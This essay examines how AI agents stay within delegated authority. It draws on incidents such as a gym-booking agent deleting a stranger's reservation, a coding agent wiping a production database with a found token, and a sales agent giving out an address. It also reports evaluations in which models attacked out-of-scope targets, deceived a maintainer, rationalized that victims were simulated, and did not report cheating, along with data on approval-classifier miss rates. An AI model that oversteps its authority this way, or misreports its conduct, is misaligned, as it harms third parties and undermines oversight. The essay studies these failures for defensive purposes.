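Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgment. Under it, Claude should stay within what its principals have asked for and authorized, and avoid high-stakes actions on its own that they have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. When they haven't addressed an action, Claude therefore has to predict whether they would prohibit it. The company would refuse if Claude asked to delete a held backup, so Claude shouldn't delete it even if no written rule forbids it. This standard covers cases that no one foresaw, but it gives no protection when Claude predicts wrongly.

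When an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Anthropic asks Claude to treat the message as a report that someone approved. Delegation through a chain of agents can't expand the original permission. If a second agent told the backup agent that the legal department had released the three held backups, the backup agent would still need to confirm this with someone authorized to release them.

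### Permissions that software can read

A service that receives a request usually checks the credential and has no access to the conversation that led to the request. Several technical standards are designed to include more detail in the credential about what the principal permitted.

OAuth is the most common way to let a program act on someone's account without the password. The user approves a request on a consent screen, and the service issues a token with one or more scopes, such as permission to read a calendar. The table compares a basic OAuth token with OpenAI's rules.

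| Part of the limit | OpenAI's scope of autonomy | Basic OAuth token |
|---|---|---|
| Resource and action | Permitted sub-goals, tools and constraints on tools | Whatever the service's scopes distinguish |
| Amount | Maximum cost | Usually none |
| Duration | Latest time, with a shutdown timer | Usually an expiry time |
| Right to delegate | Only with explicit authorization, under the same scope | Not stated, and in the common form anyone who holds the token can use it |
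| Who may widen it | The original user or developer | The user, by consenting again |
| Revocation | An order to stop work | The service cancels the token, if it supports this |

The service provider decides how narrow each scope is. If a storage service offers a single scope for deleting files, no token can grant permission to delete only 12 of 40 files. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests allows more detail, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, but only where the service supports it.

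In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, a mandate is a statement of what the agent may buy, cryptographically signed by the user. A user who is present signs the exact basket and price, and one who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit and an expiry date. The other parties to the payment can check that the user agreed to those terms and that nobody has altered them since. But the advance mandate also includes a description of the request in ordinary language, and the agent must still interpret a phrase such as "a comfortable keyboard" even when the user has signed it.

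*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes linking three tokens that identify the user, identify the agent and state what the user has delegated. A service could then distinguish the agent from its user and refuse it actions that the user could take directly. The staging server would no longer give the backup agent the user's power to delete all 40 backups, but somebody would still have to translate "old" into a rule that the server could apply.

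### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man it called Andrew had asked an agent to book gym classes, using the open-source harness OpenClaw with Claude as the model (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*). The agent first reported a way to book classes several weeks further ahead than should have been possible. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked if the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this on the person in first place, who lost the spot.

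When Andrew asked the agent to put the person back, it replied that it couldn't, according to TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*. Removing one person should have moved Andrew up to third, but IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that he took first place.

Andrew had asked whether something was possible, so the agent only needed to answer. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, pointed out in a notice that he hadn't explicitly approved removing the stranger's reservation and that the agent couldn't reverse the removal (ASD, 2026). But even explicit approval would not have been sufficient, because the reservation wasn't Andrew's to cancel and a principal can't give an agent authority that the principal doesn't have. Only the gym or the stranger could have permitted the removal.

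The user's intent therefore doesn't fully explain what went wrong. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that in such incidents an AI achieves its objective in a way that its operator did not intend. That is true here, but the agent would have been just as far outside its authority if Andrew had intended what it did. Anthropic's test of what principals would prohibit if asked also doesn't rule out such an action when the principal doesn't mind it, and Claude then has to rely on its other guidance about harm to third parties.

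Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but no regulator or police force had publicly called it an attack. IBTimes UK explains that the law fits the episode badly because the relevant offences require a person who knew that the access or change was unauthorized, and Andrew had only asked for a place in a class.

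TechRadar's editor for AI now includes a rule in his prompts that tells the agent to use "only the normal options available to an ordinary user." The rule also bans exploiting vulnerabilities, altering other people's bookings and taking irreversible action without asking. The first part is a workable version of the restrictive reading of silence, since it covers both the early bookings and the cancellation without naming either. That part wouldn't suit the backup agent, whose job requires an administrator's powers.

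### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026 while working on a task in the staging environment. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

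The agent used a token it found on the user's machine. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said the company had created the token for routine work on domain names and hadn't known it could delete production data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's write-up for Railway, confirms that the token had the broadest of four levels of access. It covered everything in the account, though a narrower token could have been limited to one project or even one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS had therefore granted access it didn't know about, and the agent treated that access as enough to go ahead.

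The agent had no authority for the deletion. The Blaze's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* reproduces a statement in which the agent admitted that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the statement includes one of the agent's standing rules, which forbade destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a volume through Railway's interface isn't a git command. On the permissive reading, the rule therefore allowed the deletion. Anyone who considered the rule's purpose would have seen that deleting a database was worse than the commands it named.

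The reasonable understanding standard gives the same result. Deleting a volume was neither necessary nor incidental to fixing a login problem, and a careful engineer would have found out what the volume contained. If the guess had been right and the agent had deleted only staging data, it would still have lacked authority, but the mistake would have done little harm.

Railway recovered the data. Its dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletions requested through the programming interface took effect immediately. The company has since extended the delay to the programming interface. The delay gives the principal time to notice that an agent has exceeded its authority, though it doesn't stop the agent from doing so. Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent can't go rogue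 through it. That may be true of the connection itself, but the PocketOS agent bypassed the safer routes by using a token it had found, and another agent could do the same wherever it finds an old token.

### The Muse sale

Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. The asking price was CA$15, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Muse accepted an offer, sent the buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m., received an automatic reply at 9:27, "Yep I'm here!", and left at 9:38. Robb learned of all this only later that night.

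Robb at first objected that he had never approved the deal or the sharing of his address. After he went through the records with Meta, it emerged that Muse had asked for permission to message buyers, either once or permanently, and that he had chosen "Allow Always," according to *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* on the Czech site SMARTmania. The messages followed a template that contained the pickup address he had entered. He had expected Muse to check with him before accepting any particular offer. Meta found no breach of its privacy settings and, according to Robb, promised to explain the permission more clearly.

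Meta and Robb can both be right, because Meta was describing what the setting allowed and Robb was describing what he had meant to permit. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* describes a separate program, Sentinel, that has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user when it judges that necessary. But a permission for "messages" covers acts as different as confirming that the keyboard is still available, giving out an address, agreeing to a price and claiming that someone is at home. Robb's permission set no minimum price or end date.

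The case for implied authority is stronger for some messages than for others. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, so sending it to a buyer who had agreed to collect the keyboard was arguably incidental to the sale. Muse's authority to accept a low offer is more doubtful, since most people selling for someone else would want to know the lowest acceptable price. Nothing implied permission to say that Robb was at home, which was false and which Muse had no basis for claiming.

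The buyer told the Guardian that he thought he was talking to Robb the whole time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026). The messages came from Robb's account, which he had connected to Muse. If the buyer had insisted on the deal, Robb's private expectation of approving each offer would probably not have helped him, for much the same reason that the shop owner has to honor the $80 sale. Robb has suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse," which would at least warn buyers that they are dealing with software.

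Robb then told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup. This instruction doesn't limit the price Muse can agree to, and it can't undo what Muse has already sent. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Los Angeles Times that users can withdraw an agent's access later but can't take back the data it has seen. They also can't take back an address that a stranger has received.

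## How well limits written in words are kept

Robb's new instruction about pickups will work only if its wording covers the case and the harness includes it in the model's input when the next buyer writes. The model must then recognize "I could come by at eight" as a proposal for a pickup and put the limit ahead of making the sale. A rule against deleting backups under legal hold can fail at any of the same points.

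Most of the recent evidence comes from cybersecurity tests, in which researchers give an agent a difficult target and tell it which systems it may attack. Because these tests are so harsh, their failure rates are a poor guide to how often an office agent breaks its rules, but they are useful for comparing different wordings of a limit.

### Stating the limit

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much difference one added sentence can make. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes its test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios in which an agent must solve a hard security challenge after earlier attempts have failed. The instructions list certain networks as in scope, but not the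 public internet, which the agent appears to have access to. Other models simulated the result of every tool call, so no real system was at risk. AISI wanted to know whether the agent would attack outsiders, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into public software that the target might use.

The researchers then added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the user's message in the ten scenarios that had produced the most violations in early testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI results for a larger set of runs, in which the edited text ruled out the internet more explicitly.

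| Reported by | Runs | Attacks with the standard text | Attacks with the explicit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 500 | 60 of 499 (12%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| AISI | All scenarios | 29% | – |
| AISI | Ten worst scenarios | 26 of 50 (52%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |

The 52% is high because AISI picked those ten scenarios for their high rates. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the 29% more exactly as 29.2%, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The 12% and 29% may differ because OpenAI's card probably reports an earlier round of the same test. OpenAI published the card on 3 September, and AISI published its own results at the end of the month. AISI had made the simulation more realistic after its early testing, partly by correcting errors that the tested model noticed. The two counts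 may also define an attack differently.

The change within each comparison matters more than the starting level. The clearer text cut the rate by a factor of about 30 in OpenAI's figures and about 6 in the ten worst scenarios. The original text listed what was in scope, so a careful reader would already have taken it to exclude the internet. Astra often did not, and one justification in its reasoning was that nobody had explicitly forbidden the attack. The added sentence rules out this permissive reading of silence, but it still failed in 4 of 49 runs of the ten worst scenarios. With so few runs, the true failure rate for those scenarios could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

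Astra often reasoned about whether its environment was real, and AISI believes this may have led to some of the attacks. An agent that attacks only what it correctly believes is a simulation is less worrying than these figures suggest. AISI had also turned off OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the figures describe the model's own restraint, not the behavior of the whole product.

AISI built this test after incidents at several organizations, including one of its own. In July 2026 it ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models, with a live internet connection so that the agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, the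 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

OpenAI (2026) explains that the prompt listed the simulated networks as in scope and several other systems as out of scope, but didn't say how the agents could use the open internet or tell them not to deceive people. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the scope. In others, the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of scope.

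The gap in the prompt only partly excuses the agent. A competent security tester would know without being told that a job on a simulated network doesn't include permission to deceive a stranger, so the agent lacked authority under the reasonable understanding standard. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent also may not hack or deceive when its instructions don't mention doing so.

In a separate set of challenges, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access anyway, and a model broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. "You have no internet access" describes what the agent can do, so it gave the model no rule to follow if the description was false. The instruction "do not contact anything outside the test network" would have given it one.

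A catch-all sentence also has a drawback, because its author has to list everything the agent legitimately needs. For the backup agent, it could read, "You may list, inspect, measure and delete backups on the staging server, and anything else is out of scope." This settles the questions about compression and the weekly backup job. But if the records of which backups production is using are on another server, the sentence also forbids the agent to check them.

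### Keeping the limit in the history

A limit can disappear when the harness condenses a long history into a summary, a step known as compaction. In the backup run, the summary might read "sixteen candidates found and checked, deletion comes next", which is accurate but omits the four exceptions. A harness can protect a standing rule by keeping it in the system prompt, which it sends to the model with every call. But facts the agent discovers during the run, such as the "legal hold" labels, are in the history that the harness compacts.

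An agent may keep the information and still not act on it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the most serious July run to find out what would have stopped the agent. They used the harness's usual process to summarize the run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

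The 16 edits gave the model facts from which it could have inferred that the attack was not allowed, but they did not change how often it attacked. The explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. This suggests that a "legal hold" label in a directory listing protects files much less than the same label with the sentence "delete nothing under legal hold", even though a person would draw the same conclusion from either.

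A failure rate of 12% is still high for a prohibition in capital letters. AISI notes that a scope instruction would often come in the system or user prompt, where it might carry more weight than in a summary. The edited summary also contained contradictory statements, which Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning. A summary written by the harness could have the same defect if the user changed a limit during the run and the summary included both the old and new versions.

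### Applying the limit to the action at hand

A model can be given the right rule and still misjudge the facts that determine whether it applies. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character and part of the exercise, in which case a rule against harming outsiders wouldn't apply. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes should sometimes lead to the opposite conclusion. The researchers see the pattern as support for the hypothesis of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets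 it continue.

An agent can also be wrong about whether anyone has approved an action. In AISI's ten worst scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action at least once in 82% of runs. No one was there to answer, so the harness returned a stock message telling it to proceed using its best judgment. Souly and colleagues found that Astra treated this message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after stating that it was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A limit that ends with "unless the user approves" works only if the agent can tell whether the user has approved. If the backup agent asked to delete the three held backups and got the same stock reply, the backups would still be on hold because no person had released them.

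OpenAI gives its deployed agents a written confirmation policy, which requires them to pause and get the user's consent before certain steps, such as purchases and some kinds of message. OpenAI tested its models with and without the policy in simulated workplace applications, including email, web browsing and sales software. It made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

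| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized external messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

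(A single category can have a higher rate than the overall figure, presumably because it covers only the tasks in which that outcome was possible.)

The policy more than halved the overall rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and cut its unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. It did less to prevent data leaks, perhaps because recognizing a purchase is easier than judging whether a document contains something a particular recipient shouldn't see. The policy made little difference to Astra. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow such a policy, so it was probably already fairly cautious without the text. Even with the policy, it made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of cases. OpenAI designed and ran these tests on its own products, and an independent tester might have chosen tasks that OpenAI's training covered less well.

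### Putting the limit above the task

An agent may take an action even after correctly judging it to be out of bounds. In AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes attacked a target that its own reasoning had classified as out of scope. Its stated reasons included that the attack was harmless by design and that it was the only route left.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured the gap between models' judgment and conduct. Starting from the same edited summary, they either let the model continue its task or asked it about the maintainer and the scope. As they added evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and the researchers think this may be partly because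 it more often suspected a test of its behavior. The result also depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

This weakens the natural safety check of quizzing an agent on its limits before it starts. The backup agent might correctly answer that held backups are off limits, then delete one forty tool calls later. Asking afterwards isn't reliable either. When AISI tested models for what it calls cheating, meaning actions outside the scope of an evaluation task, every model attempted it, and the models did not reliably report it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models described their behavior as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

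AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models toward such violations. The backup clean-up is one of these tasks, since the agent can't get below 500 GB within its limits. To test models under similar pressure, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking challenges, and planted an easier way to get an answer in the surrounding test system. Nothing blocked this shortcut, but a well-behaved agent should have known to leave it alone. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

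Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test and far worse in AISI's. OpenAI built its test after an incident involving ExploitGym problems. It did not train Astra on that setup, but it did penalize cheating on other tasks. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on two planted services doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit. AISI's results support that warning and make it hard to rank models by obedience from a single benchmark.

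Rates in ordinary work are much lower. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next turn of the conversation in a simulated workspace. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) for behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Astra's rate is about one task in 1,600, so a company that runs thousands of tasks a day would see several such cases daily. These rates include only the cases the monitor caught.

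In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor building an application on the programming platform Replit, reported that its agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He had told the agent not to make changes without permission. Replit responded in part by automatically separating development databases from production ones, which protects the production data whether or not the agent follows instructions. The failure was widely discussed, but models have improved greatly since then, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

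Newer models can still have the problem. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing protections may not be enough for future models. By December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), but that test measured whether the model could break into a well-defended simulated network, which it did in every completed run, and not whether it kept to limits.

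### A person approving each action

If an agent can't be trusted to apply a limit, the harness can ask a person to approve each tool call. Claude Code long did this by default for commands and changes to files. However, people can develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading that OpenAI warns about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of those commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

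Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding study in a specially prepared environment. They knew that Anthropic was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these rates compare different people, but the drop is what one would expect if attention wears out.

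The testers had nothing to lose because they were not working on their own projects. An engineer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too pessimistic for that case. But many real users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, much as Robb chose "Allow Always" for Muse. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

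People seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. They may have rejected some plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but a plan also gives a reviewer much more to judge than a single command does. The backup agent would probably get a more careful answer by sending one list of the twelve backups it intends to delete, with their ages and the results of the checks, than by asking about each one separately.

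### A second model checking each action

Auto mode in Claude Code hands most approvals to another model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. Some tool calls skip the classifier, including file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder. Most others go through it, including shell commands, web requests and delegating work to another agent. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes-or-no verdict and leans toward blocking. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

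The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It removes tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. The classifier decides whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. By the same rule, Andrew's question about the gym waiting list would not have authorized the agent to remove anyone.

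The rule needs special handling when one agent gives work to another, because the second agent receives the first agent's instruction as a user message, so everything in it looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment at handoff, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
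|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is the most relevant figure for authority limits because those actions came from real sessions in which an agent had overstepped. That is about nine of the 52, and the sample is so small that the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

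In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but didn't mention force-pushing, which can overwrite a project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. So the classifier, like the agent, has trouble judging how much a vague request permits.

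Auto mode still did far better than the paid testers, blocking 937 of the same 1,053 planted commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. Neither stopped 110 of the planted commands. However, these commands were clearly dangerous, and it is harder to catch an ordinary-looking command that goes slightly beyond what the user meant. A full comparison would also need the number of harmless commands that each side refused.

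Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Apollo Research, an outside firm, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic designed auto mode, ran or commissioned all these tests, and published the later ones to justify making auto mode the default. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

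In the backup clean-up, the classifier would have trouble telling protected backups from eligible ones. Given only the user's one-line request, it would probably block a command that deleted sixteen backups at once, for the same reason as with the branches. If the user wrote out every limit, the classifier would see the rule about legal holds and see that the agent had checked each candidate, but not the results of those checks. A command to delete a held backup would therefore look just like one to delete any of the twelve eligible backups. A person approving the commands one by one would have the same problem unless the prompt displayed the label.

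Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard uncommitted work. Anthropic's examples do not include legal holds on a company's backups. Administrators can add their own blocking rules, and a rule naming the three held backups would give the classifier the information needed to recognize those deletions, as long as someone kept the list up to date.

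## What an agent should do when it is blocked

After the backup agent has deleted the twelve backups it is allowed to delete, the server is at 560 GB. The only remaining backups older than 24 weeks are the three under legal hold and the one that production is using. The agent has run into an exception, which is any event or discovery that prevents it from continuing as planned within its limits. The right response depends on the kind of exception. Repeating a command is appropriate after a network fault but not after a refusal, because a refusal is somebody's decision.

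### Kinds of exception

| Exception | In the backup clean-up | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | The connection drops during a deletion | Check what happened, then retry or use another permitted route |
| Refusal by someone entitled to refuse | The backup program rejects a deletion because of a legal hold | Leave that backup alone and report the refusal |
| Missing information | Nobody has defined "old" | Look for the answer, and ask if it isn't there |
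| Goal out of reach inside the limits | 560 GB is the lowest the agent can get | Finish the authorized work, stop and report |

Even a retry after a fault can do damage. If the connection drops just after the agent sends a delete command, the server may already have carried it out. Repeating a command to delete a particular file does no harm, but repeating "delete the oldest backup" deletes another backup. Payments and messages can also be sent twice, so the agent should check whether the first attempt went through before it tries again.

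If the fault persists, the agent can switch to another tool that its principal allows, or report which part of the work it couldn't do. OpenAI tested whether models are honest about what they couldn't do by giving them tasks that would normally need a web search while the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

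People who can't instruct an agent can still refuse its requests. A gym can turn down a booking, and a legal department can decline to release a backup, though neither is the agent's principal. A refusal also covers other ways of doing what was refused. If the backup program rejects a deletion because of a legal hold, the shell's delete command might still remove the file, but using it would defeat the refusal. If the program had only timed out, using the shell command could be acceptable.

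A blocked agent often can't tell a fault from a refusal. "Access denied" may mean that an administrator decided to protect the file, or only that a token has expired. It makes sense to treat the message as a refusal until someone who controls the file says otherwise. If the cause was only a fault, waiting causes some delay, but working around a real refusal could destroy a backup that was on hold.

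When an agent can't reach its goal, it has to decide how much of the work to do. The user asked for old backups to be deleted, and the twelve deletions are within the limits and useful even if the server stays above 500 GB, so the agent has good reason to make them, stop at 560 GB and report. A user who would rather keep every backup and buy more disk space would want the agent to ask first. An exception rule in the original instruction could have settled whether to delete or ask.

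The report should give the user enough information to decide what to do next. It should name the twelve deleted backups and explain why each of the four protected ones is still there. If the legal department released all three held backups, deleting them would bring the server to exactly 500 GB, which still misses the goal. Lowering the age limit from 24 to 20 weeks would make four more backups eligible, and deleting those would bring the server to 480 GB, provided none of them is protected. The agent can point this out, but only the user can change the age limit.

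### SHIELDA's classification

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a much finer classification, meant for software that chooses a response automatically. It identifies 36 types of exception from a review of 55 studies and sorts them into 12 groups by the part of the system where the failure starts, such as the goal, the memory, a tool or another agent. It also records whether each type arises while the agent is reasoning and planning, while it is acting, or in either phase.

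The backup request combines two of the types, an ambiguous goal and an unclear target. When a user tells a music tutoring agent "this is too slow", the goal is ambiguous because the complaint could be about the playback or the pace of the lessons. When a user says "click this button" and there are several buttons, the goal is clear but the target isn't. In the backup request, the word "old" leaves the target unclear, and the goal is ambiguous because the user might mainly have wanted the old backups gone or the server below 500 GB.

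Recording the phase matters because an error can appear long after its cause. Suppose a deletion fails with "file not found" because the agent is working from an outdated list. Retrying won't help, so the agent has to list the directory again. Zhou and colleagues criticize existing methods for handling only the visible error and for having no planned next step if the first remedy fails.

In their design, a classifier identifies the type of exception and picks a response from a prepared set. Each response specifies how to handle the failed step, how the run proceeds, and whether to restore the earlier state. For a timed-out deletion, the agent could retry once, move on to the next backup if the retry fails, and restore nothing because nothing has changed. The researchers tested the design in a case study of one agent, AutoPR, where it recovered from a failure caused by faulty reasoning. One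 case can't establish how often the classifier would identify an exception correctly.

None of the 36 types covers a refusal by someone entitled to refuse. An access-denied message would probably count as a failed tool call, for which retrying is a natural remedy. The type closest to the backup agent's problem is a conflicting goal, but Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a request for a ticket that is both cheap and fast, where the agent can balance price against speed. The backup agent has no authority to trade a legal hold for disk space. The list also includes "stopping too early", and a classifier that looked only at the unmet goal might give that label to a correct stop at 560 GB and send the agent back to work.

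### When to ask

Let *p* be the probability that an action is unauthorized, *L* the loss if the agent carries out an unauthorized action, and *c* the cost of asking, including the person's time and the delay. Going ahead without asking has an expected loss of *pL*. Asking someone who always gives the right answer costs *c*. The agent should therefore ask when

*pL* > *c*

Suppose the record of legal holds is hard to read and the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that a backup is on it. If *L* is $50,000 and *c* is $10, going ahead has an expected loss of $1,000, 100 times the cost of asking. With these costs, the agent should ask whenever *p* is above 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

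People also approve things they should refuse. If the person catches only a fraction *d* of unauthorized requests, asking costs *c* plus the expected loss from the ones that get through, *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Asking is better when *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

*pdL* > *c*

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. With *d* = 0.136, *pdL* is $136, which is more than the $10 cost of the question, so the agent should still ask. Asking reduces the total expected cost from $1,000 to $874, of which $10 is for the question and $864 is for the mistakes the person misses. The agent should now ask only when the probability of a mistake is above about one in 680, rather than one in 5,000.

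The remaining $864 is a reason to consider doing nothing, an option the model doesn't include. Freeing another 20 GB may be worth only a few dollars, in which case leaving the backup alone is better than asking or going ahead. The agent may also be able to reduce *p* by checking another record, which takes one more tool call. It can raise *d* by asking a clear question, for example one that names the backup and explains why its status is uncertain.

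The model treats each question separately, though every extra prompt adds to approval fatigue and so lowers *d* for the next one. It also leaves out the chance that the person refuses something harmless, and it counts a rare disaster at its average loss, which a company that couldn't survive the disaster would not accept. If nobody is available to answer, the agent needs a default, and for an action it can't undo, the default should be not to take it.

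More seriously, *pL* mixes permission with harm. If an agent knows that an action is unauthorized, *p* is 1, and under the formula it can still go ahead whenever the loss is smaller than the cost of a question. It could then take anything worth less than $10. An agent should therefore use the formula only when it is unsure whether it has permission.

### Whether agents ask at the right time

Under either version of the test, agents should ask more readily as the possible loss, *L*, grows. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested responded to something like *p*, the uncertainty about the target, and largely ignored *L*. *CLEAT*'s accuracy score for the agent also leaves out *L*, because it counts a needless question and a failure to ask as equal errors. With the figures above, the loss from failing to ask about a held backup is 5,000 times the loss from a needless question.

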